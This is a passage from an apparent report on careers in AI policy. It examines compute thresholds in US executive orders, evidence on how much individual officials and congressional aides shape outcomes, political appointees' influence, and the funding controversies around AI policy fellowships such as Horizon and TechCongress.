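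Officials also run consultations. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the serious ones, and a court can strike down the rule if they don't. Once a rule is in force, other officials decide whom to investigate and what counts as compliance. Officials can also turn a general instruction into a detailed duty. Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity called for binding directives to protect civilian agencies, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued one eight days later. According to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, the directive made agencies stop relying mainly on fixed severity scores when deciding which software flaws to repair first.

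### The 10^26 threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the secretary of commerce to make companies report on the most powerful "dual-use foundation models". The order required them to describe their training plans, how they protected a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests in which people tried to draw out dangerous abilities (Federal Register, 2023). It based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

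Under the order, the commerce secretary would define which models and computing clusters the duty covered, after consulting four other senior officials. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also applied to computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. A real training run would take several weeks, since clusters never run at full speed.

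An official told reporters that the drafters had set the threshold to miss existing models but probably catch the next generation, according to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. The law firm notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 318 times less computing power than the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25, which the European Union chose for its AI law, would have covered GPT-4 immediately. The higher threshold probably made the rule easier for companies to accept, and it gave officials time to prepare.

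Computing power is a crude measure of danger. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, warn that it does not track every risk and that better algorithms could sharply reduce the computing power a powerful model needs. They recommend using a threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely. The order mostly did this, since it required developers to report models that crossed its threshold but did not ban them.

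Outsiders helped draft the order. In a hostile letter, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), accused the research organisation RAND of helping with censorship and demanded details of its role, but he also collected what others had reported. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged helping the White House. A spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the section containing the threshold. Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. None of these accounts identifies who chose 10^26. Matheny had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House until 2022, so RAND knew the people it was advising.

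In September 2024, a Commerce bureau proposed permanent thresholds, as Covington & Burling reported. It kept the 10^26 threshold, changed the technical definition of a cluster and asked for quarterly reports. The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, just under 15 months after it was issued. Cruz's letter quotes an April 2024 RAND paper that had warned this could happen and suggested that Congress consider a more permanent law.

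The 10^26 figure stayed in use after the order ended. California used it in its 2025 law on frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors used it again in July 2026. Later drafters may simply have found it convenient to copy a definition that companies and their lawyers already knew. The people who wrote the definition seem to have had more lasting influence through this figure than through the reporting duty, which never got a permanent rule.

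Trump's June 2026 order instead sets its threshold using classified tests of hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls systems that cross it "covered frontier models". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the NSA's director makes the final decision on each model and that Congress gets no unclassified summary. The administration had still not published its framework in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. An official who helps design these tests has a great deal of discretion, but outside researchers cannot point out mistakes in the threshold because they cannot see it.

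### How much difference one official makes

Economists have measured how much individual officials affect routine government work, where results are easier to compare. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. They left out services and construction, and used the text of each contract to group nearly identical goods.

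A hospital that pays too much might have a poor buyer, or it might be badly run whoever does the buying. The economists could separate the two because Russian procurement officers often change employers, and some buy for several organisations at once. The average officer worked with 5.2 organisations, and the average organisation with 4.8 officers. In simplified form, their model is:

log(price) = features of the purchase + officer effect + organisation effect + error

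If prices fall at several organisations when the same officer takes over, the model attributes the fall to that officer. Officers and organisations together explained 39 per cent of the variation in prices, and each accounted for roughly half of that. Raising the worst quarter of buyers to the 75th percentile would have cut spending by about 12 per cent, or $10 billion a year.

Best and colleagues also found that a rule's effects can vary greatly depending on who applies it. For part of each year, Russia gave domestic manufacturers of certain goods a 15 per cent advantage in auctions. The policy cut prices by about 12 per cent when the least effective quarter of officials ran the auction but by only 0.7 per cent with the most effective quarter, and some of the most effective officials paid more. It would help someone drafting an AI rule to find out which office will enforce it, and how good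 that office is, before settling the details.

In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Fenizia (2022) studied managers who moved between offices of Italy's social security agency. An anti-corruption law forces managers of the agency's main offices to move every five years. Fenizia measured productivity by the number of claims each worker processed, giving more weight to complicated claims. A manager one standard deviation better than average (better than roughly five in six colleagues) raised an office's productivity by 10 per cent. Differences between managers explained 9 per cent of the variation in productivity, about a third as much as lasting differences between offices.

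These managers could hardly hire or fire anyone. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a productive manager took over, perhaps because the manager gave the better tasks to more productive juniors. Quality did not suffer. But Fenizia also cites a study by Janke and colleagues, which found that chief executives of large British public hospitals could not systematically improve performance. Managers may have less effect on a large organisation with many aims, and a policy department is closer to that.

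Applying these percentages to AI policy would be a mistake, because a purchase has a price and a benefits office can count its claims, but nobody agrees on a unit of good policy. The Russian buyers also repeated one task many times, while policy officials may write a threshold once and then send it to dozens of colleagues for comment. That review dilutes each drafter's contribution, but whatever survives it applies to every company the rule covers. The studies still make it hard to believe that officials are interchangeable, even when they follow detailed rules, and policy officials usually have looser ones.

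### Autonomy through reputation

An official with a good idea still needs politicians to allow it. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied how US agencies won autonomy between 1862 and 1928. He considers an agency autonomous when it pursues its own aims over a long period and politicians go along with it, although they would have preferred something else. He argues that an agency needs the ability to carry out its plans and a reputation for doing something valuable that nobody else can do. It also needs support from several groups with little else in common, so that politicians of either party would suffer politically for opposing it.

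Carpenter's examples include Harvey Wiley, who became the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist in the early 1880s. Wiley tested food additives, worked with doctors and women's clubs, and campaigned for the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which his own bureau then enforced. The Interior Department never built a comparable reputation and won much less freedom.

Carpenter's later book on the Food and Drug Administration, *Reputation and Power* (2010), describes how Frances Kelsey, an official there, delayed the sale of thalidomide in the United States. She had been in her job for only about a month when she received the application in September 1960. The law let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly told the manufacturer that its safety evidence was incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. In late 1961 doctors in Europe linked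 the drug to severe birth defects, and the next year Congress strengthened the law. Kelsey had a doctorate in pharmacology and the support of her superiors, and she might have given way if she had lacked either.

Kelsey's post already carried a legal power. Few AI officials have anything similar, so most would have to build a reputation as Wiley did, which took him more than twenty years. Reputation may also help explain why the White House chose the NSA to test AI's hacking abilities. CAISI had some admirers, but the NSA had decades of standing with the officials who run national security.

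Independence has become riskier for American career officials. In June 2026, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) moved a long list of policy posts into a new category. Agencies must still fill these posts on merit, but can now dismiss the holders without the usual procedures. The government's personnel office had earlier estimated that about 50,000 posts might qualify. The order justifies the change by the president's need for accountable staff, and cites a finding that only a quarter of federal supervisors believed they could remove a seriously underperforming employee. The difficulty of removing such employees is a real problem, but the change also makes it easier to dismiss officials for unwelcome advice, and it covers the kind of posts where an AI specialist could contribute most.

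### Getting in and moving up

Most US federal jobs require citizenship. Many national security posts also need a clearance, which can take many months, and 80,000 Hours warns that current illegal drug use will generally disqualify an applicant, including marijuana use in states that have legalized it. Britain lets Irish citizens, and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work there, apply for most civil service jobs. A Canadian specialist with that right could therefore advise a minister in London, but in most cases could not join a department in Washington. The highest British clearance usually requires long residence in the country.

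Promotion is slow in both countries. An American with a master's degree typically starts at grade 9 of the federal pay scale, on about $70,000 in Washington. The scale stops at grade 15, at just under $200,000. Federal employees have long had to spend at least a year in a grade before promotion, so the five steps from 9 to 15 (most people skip 10) take at least five years. They usually take much longer, because promotion to the upper grades depends on vacancies. According to a simple model published by 80,000 Hours, someone who works for the government in Washington can expect to spend an average of 6 per cent of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the level above grade 15. That is about two and a half years out of 40, though most employees never reach that level.

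British graduates can move up a little faster at first. The Fast Stream, a training scheme for future leaders, can take them in about four years to a grade where they manage a small policy team, though reaching the senior civil service commonly takes a decade or more. Most officials are generalists who move between subjects, partly because changing jobs is often the only way to get a significant pay rise. Tom Sasse and Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimated in *Moving On* (2019) that excessive turnover cost the civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year. A specialist who stays with AI for five years might easily become the person in the department who remembers why a policy exists, but would probably give up some pay and promotion.

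Pay also affects who stays. In 2014 Italy capped the highest public salaries. *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) found that affected managers became 10 percentage points more likely to leave for the private sector, and that the most productive were especially likely to go. It estimates that the cap lowered the productivity of public management by about 2 per cent and saved only 0.1 per cent of employment costs. The pull of private-sector pay is probably even stronger for people who could work at a frontier AI company.

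Specialists who already have a career can skip most of the usual promotions. US agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits for up to two years at a time, usually for no more than four years in total. The US Tech Force, a hiring scheme that began in December 2025, offers technologists two-year posts, many paying $150,000 or more. Trump's June 2026 order widened its routes into cybersecurity, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware. But most Tech Force recruits will build and run software for agencies, so anyone who wants to write AI policy should ask what the post involves. British departments can take people on secondment, or appoint them for up to two years without an open competition.

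Specialists who are hired quickly can also lose their jobs quickly. Biden's 2023 executive order started a drive to recruit AI experts, which brought in more than 200 people within about a year. In February 2025 the new administration began dismissing probationary employees across the government, and recent recruits were the easiest to remove.

### Buchanan and Sacks

Political appointees can take up their posts without first working their way up the civil service. 80,000 Hours considers these jobs more influential than career posts because appointees set strategy, but the jobs almost always go to people linked with the president's party. Even past donations to the other party can rule someone out. Senate-confirmed appointees have typically stayed for about two and a half years.

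Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was writing about machine learning for policymakers at Harvard in about 2016. He then became a professor at Georgetown University and worked at its technology policy centre. He joined the National Security Council under Biden and later moved to the chief of staff's office. In December 2024 an interviewer asked him what he could do about power supplies for AI, given that companies paid for data centres and local governments controlled much of the permitting. According to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan replied that the White House had brought together the heads of AI, chip, data centre and electricity companies and had sped up permits. He added that government moves much faster when the chief of staff's office cares about something.

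With 42 days left in office, Buchanan expected the Trump administration to keep most of Biden's approach, and he was partly right. On 14 January 2025 Biden signed an order to speed up the building of data centres and clean power for them. Trump revoked it in July and issued his own order to speed up data centres, without the emphasis on clean power. Both presidents wanted data centres built faster, and that part of the policy survived, though it had the least to do with safety.

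David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He worked part-time, up to 130 days a year, and the White House gave him waivers to keep some investments while working on AI. Collin Burns lost his post at CAISI within days, probably because he had worked for Anthropic. The president's trust seems to have mattered more than any general rule about conflicts of interest.

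Sacks may have had his clearest effect after he stepped down as czar. On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign the order on frontier models, and some company executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks phoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system in practice. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start.

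Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. The May draft had given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. The signed version allowed 30 days, although some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks was not solely responsible for the change, since Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Other appointees wanted more control over AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign, and the economic adviser Kevin Hassett had suggested approving AI models much as regulators approve medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

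Buchanan and Sacks got most of their influence from their access to powerful people rather than from their formal powers. Buchanan could get other offices to act because they knew he worked for the chief of staff, and Sacks could call the president. The officials who had prepared the May draft had the expertise and the relevant jobs, but they still lost 60 days of access in under two weeks. An AI safety specialist could have as much influence as Sacks only under a president who liked and trusted them, which is hard to plan a career around.

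### A junior post as a first step

80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level US civil service job to influence AI policy, because reaching a senior one usually takes so long. It makes an exception for people who are already fairly senior in government or have relevant experience from elsewhere, since they can enter at a higher grade. For others, it suggests building expertise outside the civil service first, for example at a think tank or through a fellowship.

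That advice seems right for most Americans who think the important decisions on AI will come within a few years. A new recruit in a large department could spend those years on procurement forms, and the new employment category has made job security a weaker reason to join. Outside experience is also useful to someone who never gets a government job.

Junior posts can still be worthwhile. Kelsey had little seniority when the thalidomide application reached her, and the Russian buyers who saved money were mostly middle-ranking staff. A career official can often work for presidents of both parties, while an appointee has to wait for the right president. Officials also learn things that are hard to learn from outside, such as which lawyer will object to a clause and which deadlines are firm. The job matters more than its grade. A junior post in the small Commerce team that writes chip export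 rules could be more useful than a senior one in an office that has nothing to do with AI.

The case is stronger in Britain, where ministers rely less on political appointees and policy teams are often small. A graduate who joins the right team may be drafting advice on frontier AI within months, but nobody can count on getting that posting.

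## How much do legislative staff and fellows shape the law?

A specialist can work on the text of a law sooner in the US Congress than in most government departments, because congressional offices are small and staff turnover is high. British MPs employ researchers too, but government lawyers write most British bills, so those researchers mainly work on parliamentary questions and amendments.

### From an idea to a final text

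The idea for a bill can come from a member, a voter, a lobbyist or an aide. On AI, many members start with few specific ideas. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on the subject. These aides choose both the problem to address and the solution.

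Aides in the member's personal office usually turn the idea into a bill. They read up on it, talk to agencies, companies and campaigners, and work out the wording with Congress's lawyers. Sometimes a lobbyist supplies a finished draft and the aide edits it. The aide also looks for other offices to support the bill, and members who join before its introduction become "original co-sponsors". When Senator Todd Young helped write AI legislation in 2023, his legislative director and a legislative assistant led the work, according to Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023). One had worked at Akin Gump, a law and lobbying firm, and the other had been with Young since he was in the House.

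Once a member introduces the bill, it goes to a committee, where most bills die. Committee aides help the chair decide which bills get a hearing. They find witnesses, write questions for members to ask and negotiate with the other party's aides. If the chair schedules a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it, committee aides often prepare a replacement text that contains the deals they have made so far. Other committee aides run communications or manage the staff and the political strategy, as LegBranch's *How committee staffers clear the runway for legislative action in Congress* explains.

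Party leaders decide whether a bill gets time on the floor. The last changes often come in talks between the House and the Senate, or when leaders add the bill to a bigger one, such as the annual defence bill. By then the aide who wrote the first draft may have no say in the text, or may have left Congress.

Legislative staff have little time for any one subject. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, report that a House member can employ at most 18 people full-time, and that only about a quarter of House aides work on legislation at any one time. In their data from 2016 to 2022, the average aide earned just under $45,000 a year and stayed a little over two years. According to the *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on a survey of staff, the average legislative aide works on two to six issues every day. Mills and Selin (2017) report that committee staff also fell over 20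 years, by 35 per cent in the House and 15 per cent in the Senate. An AI specialist who joins a member's office may be the only person there who understands the technology, but will probably also have to cover subjects such as farm loans and veterans' hospitals.

### Experience in Congress

Political scientists have tried to measure what staff add by looking at how far members' bills get. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) scores House members by how many of their bills reached each of five stages, from introduction to law. Major bills count the most and commemorative bills the least, with ordinary bills in between. The average member scores 1 in each two-year Congress. The researchers checked whether the same member scored higher when their legislative aides had more combined years of experience in Congress.

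Personal aides' combined years of experience made no clear difference to the average member's score (p = 0.11), but they did for committee chairs. When a chair's aides had about 7.5 more years of experience between them, the chair's score rose by one point, roughly what getting one more major bill into law would add. Among first-term members, five more years of staff experience went with an 11 per cent higher score. Larger staffs and higher spending on staff had no measurable benefit.

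The experience of an office's most experienced aide seemed to matter more than the total experience of its staff. When that aide had five more years in Congress, the member's score was about 17 per cent higher on average, and 36 per cent higher if the member was a chair.

Crosson and colleagues compared each member with himself or herself over time. This only partly answers the objection that keen lawmakers simply keep better staff, though the researchers said the answer was complete. A member who expects a busy two years may persuade a veteran aide to stay. First-term members have no earlier terms to compare, so the researchers had to compare different people. A new member who hires a veteran instead of a campaign worker may have arrived with more interest in passing laws. The estimate for this group is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to 21 per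 cent.

In 1995, the House stopped letting certain groups of members use official resources to employ shared staff. The members who had led these groups became less effective lawmakers, according to LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*. They had not chosen to lose their aides, so a change in their own ambitions is less likely to explain the decline.

Ommundsen (2023), in *The Institution's Knowledge*, found that Senate committees got more done when their senior aides had more years of experience, but got less done when their junior staff had more. It seems unlikely that junior aides become harmful by staying, so perhaps committees where they stay for years without promotion have other problems.

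These findings are not very encouraging for newcomers, since time in Congress seems to be what helps. The studies did not measure knowledge of AI, which could matter more on a technical bill than a few years' experience with procedure. Still, a newcomer would do well to find an office with a veteran who can get a good draft through a committee. A first-term member may be quicker to hire someone new, but neither of them would know how the House works. On a Senate committee, a junior specialist's influence will depend mostly on whether a senior aide takes their advice.

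This is an unusually good time to look for a legislative staff job. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to a roundup by Lau and colleagues, so committees should get new chairs in January 2027. The new chairs and first-term members will probably be hiring around then.

### How much one aide contributes

Kao and Ji tried to separate the aides' contribution from the member's. They followed House aides who changed offices, much as Best and colleagues followed Russian procurement officers. Their task was harder because an office produces bills as a team and nobody records who wrote what. In simplified form, their model is:

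bills from an office in a quarter = sum of its aides' effects + office effect + quarter effect + error

The data covered 732 representatives and about 15,000 aides, of whom roughly 2,800 moved.

Aides accounted for about 40 per cent of the gap between high-output and low-output offices. If one office produces 20 bills a quarter and another produces 10, differences between their aides explain four of the ten extra bills on this estimate. One method gave 49 per cent, and including aides who never moved raised the figure to about 65 per cent. The aides' share fell to between 20 and 25 per cent for bills that got out of committee or passed the House, where committee staff and party leaders have more control, but was about 40 per cent for bills that became law.

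Most of this contribution came from a few aides. The typical aide had almost no effect on the number of bills, partly because most aides do other work, but a handful seemed as productive as a representative. Legislative assistants and directors contributed far more than chiefs of staff, who run the office. An aide's effect appeared in the first quarter after the move and disappeared as soon as the aide left.

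The study's measure of output is weaker than its statistics. Kao and Ji counted every bill that a member originally co-sponsored, about 16 per office each quarter. Other offices will have written many of those bills, so an aide could raise the count just by advising the boss to sign more of them. It is somewhat reassuring that aides also accounted for about 40 per cent of the difference in the effectiveness score, which gives major bills more weight, though a second method put their share at 29 per cent. An aide who brings in ideas from a friendly lobbyist also gets credit for the lobbyist's work.

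The researchers also estimated how aides affect the politics of a bill. Members accounted for about 70 per cent of the difference between offices on the usual left-right scale. Within each party, aides seemed to pull the most extreme members slightly towards the middle, but this effect was close to zero when the researchers measured bills' positions another way. Aides accounted for 78 per cent of the difference on a second scale, which is meant to capture less partisan disagreements. Scholars have never agreed on what that scale measures, so the figure is hard to interpret.

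Kao and Ji advise newcomers to take legislative jobs, work for productive members and concentrate on issues that do not divide the parties. This is sensible advice for AI specialists, and some AI issues still have support from both parties. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, have written joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. But all these studies count bills or weigh them by importance, so they would hardly capture the work of an aide who spent a year getting one definition right in one law, even if that definition determined which AI developers the law covered.

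### How the fellowships work

Congressional offices prefer to hire people who have already worked in Congress, which makes it hard for technical specialists to get a first job there. Fellowships offer another way in. An outside organisation selects and pays the fellow, so the office gets an expert for free.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that began placing fellows in 2022, focuses on AI and biotechnology. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test, according to Horizon's latest call, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, then spend April and May applying to host organisations with Horizon's help. For 2027, the base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows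 and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so a recent graduate usually cannot reach Congress this way. A doctorate or about three years of relevant work generally qualifies someone for the fellow level, which can lead to a placement in Congress or an agency.

By early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was training another 35, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. Only some of those placed worked in Congress.

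TechCongress sends technologists only to Congress. Travis Moore, a former House aide, founded it after he struggled with a cybersecurity bill and had to ask a large technology company for help. It had placed 140 people by February 2026, according to the Roll Call column *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The latest group has 15 fellows, whose subjects include AI, privacy and export controls (TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*). Early-career fellows need two to six years of experience, which can include a graduate technical degree. They receive the equivalent of $73,500 a year, and senior fellows receive $96,720 (TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*). Applicants need no government experience, but they must be US citizens, with an exception for some people who came to the country as children (TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*).

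The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much larger and older programme. For about 50 years it has paid for scientists to work in government, and in 2023 it placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies, according to the Politico report *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). Most applicants need a doctorate, though engineers can qualify with a master's degree and some years of work experience.

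### Do fellows stay?

Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. "Policy" includes think tanks, so the figure does not show how many became officials or legislative staff. In 2023, Moore of TechCongress told Bordelon that two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could, because offices lacked the money.

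Pay may be an obstacle for Horizon's fellows too. A fellow on $130,000 could earn more than the legislative director who supervises them, and would probably have to take a large pay cut to stay.

These figures all come from the programmes themselves, and none has a comparison group. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and the programmes pick the strongest applicants. Many might have found policy jobs anyway. Horizon's placement rate of nearly 100 per cent is also less impressive because the host offices do not pay for the fellows. A fair test would compare how many fellows and narrowly rejected applicants were working in government a few years later.

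The closest thing to an outside evaluation is *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Its researchers interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in Washington policy. The fellows all said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But former fellows have reason to be grateful, so their accounts of what they would have done without the money are weak evidence. Founders Pledge recommended giving to Horizon but thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

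### What fellows have changed

TechCongress says its fellows' duties include writing legislation and preparing hearings and markups, so at least some fellows do the same work as permanent aides. It is much harder to trace a particular clause to a fellow than to show that fellows do this work.

The best-documented case involves students from a smaller programme at Stanford University. In 2023 one fellow, Liana Keesing, helped to organise a Senate committee hearing on how the government buys AI. The hearing contributed to the PREPARED for AI Act, a bill about how federal agencies should buy and use AI. The next summer another fellow, called Jia in Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy*, joined the team that finished the text and worked to get it out of committee. The committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. Even in this case, the published account does not identify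 any of the bill's wording as Jia's.

Other cases suggest influence but don't prove it. The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked at two fellows whom Horizon had profiled. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other researched them at the Commerce bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. The newspaper also asked Senator Banks whether a Horizon fellow in his office had helped with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not reply. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

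It seems that no one can confidently attribute any enacted AI provision to a fellow. This is only weak evidence that fellows have had no effect, because offices rarely reveal who drafted what and Congress has passed few laws on AI. Still, fellows' short stays probably limit their influence. If Kao and Ji are right that an aide's effect ends when the aide leaves, a fellow who stays for a year can shape a law only if the bill is moving that year or the fellow gets a permanent job afterwards.

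### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that money from Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it had set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI companies, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

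Two months later Bordelon reported on six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 per cent of the money for this group. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft and OpenAI. Horizon contributed $150,000. AAAS said that the companies had no say in whom it chose or where the fellows worked, and that none of the five companies was funding its main programme that year.

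Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight objected to both arrangements. He thinks fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit those funders. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that paying through Horizon was meant to hide the link with Open Philanthropy, and wanted full disclosure. The AI researcher Deborah Raji was more worried that people focused on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licences would protect the biggest companies from competition.

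Horizon replied that host organisations direct everything its fellows do, and that it takes no policy positions. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that the senator's fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's office said that its Horizon fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy.

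### What the rules require

Politico and the Washington Examiner cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for Horizon's placements. That law mainly covers executive agencies. People on loan to an agency must follow most of the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, including a ban on handling matters in which they or their usual employer has a financial interest.

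Congress has its own rules for fellows. A Senate fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the code of conduct for Senate employees. If an outside body pays someone to work in a Senate office for more than four weeks, Rule 41 requires the supervisor to tell the Ethics Committee who is paying and how much. Under House guidance, fellowships are mainly educational, and offices should not assign work that would benefit the sponsor, other than through what the fellow learns.

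These rules deal far better with financial interests than with ideological ones. If an engineer on loan from a company to a committee wrote that company a tax break, that would plainly break the rules. It is much less clear whether a foundation "benefits" when Congress adopts a policy that the foundation's donors believe in. A supervisor's report would also normally name Horizon as the payer but not Horizon's funders. TechCongress says its standards go beyond the congressional ones and that no funder provides more than 20 per cent of its budget. Horizon depends more on one source. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, of which $11.8 million, or 39 per cent, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

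### Which objections Horizon has answered

Nobody has produced evidence for the charge that Horizon's donors give its fellows orders, and an office that disliked a fellow's work could ignore it. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it less likely that they were placed to promote a single programme. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

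Supervision is a weaker safeguard against the subtler influence fellows have through what they leave out. Offices take fellows for expertise they lack, so a supervisor may not notice which options are missing from a memo. A fellow can leave things out without being dishonest. Someone who has spent years studying how AI could help to make biological weapons will naturally rank that risk near the top.

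Horizon also affects the agenda through the people it selects. In late 2023, most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology and only one worked on space, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon later dropped that wording. By contrast, Moore, who runs TechCongress, considers it a warning sign when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Raji's complaint about priorities is therefore partly right, even if every fellow follows the host's instructions. But Horizon never promised to cover every harm from technology, and other groups can fund specialists in bias or privacy.

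Horizon has made only some of the disclosures Skaggs asked for. It names its fellows and their placements on its website, but when Politico asked how much of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer. Horizon could easily publish that share every year.

The charge that the fellows serve AI companies is harder to judge. Horizon says it takes no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz has promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson argued that rules for frontier models would burden the largest developers most, while Raji and others expect such rules to protect those developers. Knowing who supervises a fellow does not help to settle this economic disagreement. The charge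 applies more directly to the AAAS group, since companies that Congress might regulate were helping to pay for staff in the offices writing the rules.

Politico's headline claim that the network "took over Washington" now looks exaggerated. By 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others were lobbying hard against strict rules, and some lawmakers had become less worried about advanced AI, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Congress has not passed a licensing law.

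Getting rid of privately funded fellows would also leave aides more dependent on other outsiders. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, June 2026) reported that an industry non-profit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. A fellow who works in the office every day can at least tell colleagues what such a briefing left out.

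Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who generally welcomes the fellowships, asked in Transformer why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself. He had earlier complained to Bordelon that fellows leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up its own knowledge. Committees can also borrow civil servants, usually for a year, while their agencies keep paying them. Mills and Selin describe these "detailees" as a cheap and often overlooked source of expertise. Detailees avoid the problem of private donors, but they come from the executive branch, which the committee may be trying to oversee, and they leave as soon as fellows do.

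## Can AI safety candidates win office, and what can they do there?

An AI safety specialist can run for Congress rather than work as a fellow or aide, who must persuade a member to act. Very few AI safety specialists have run, so the best evidence on their chances comes from the scientists, doctors and engineers who ran in 2018 and 2020.

### How often scientists win

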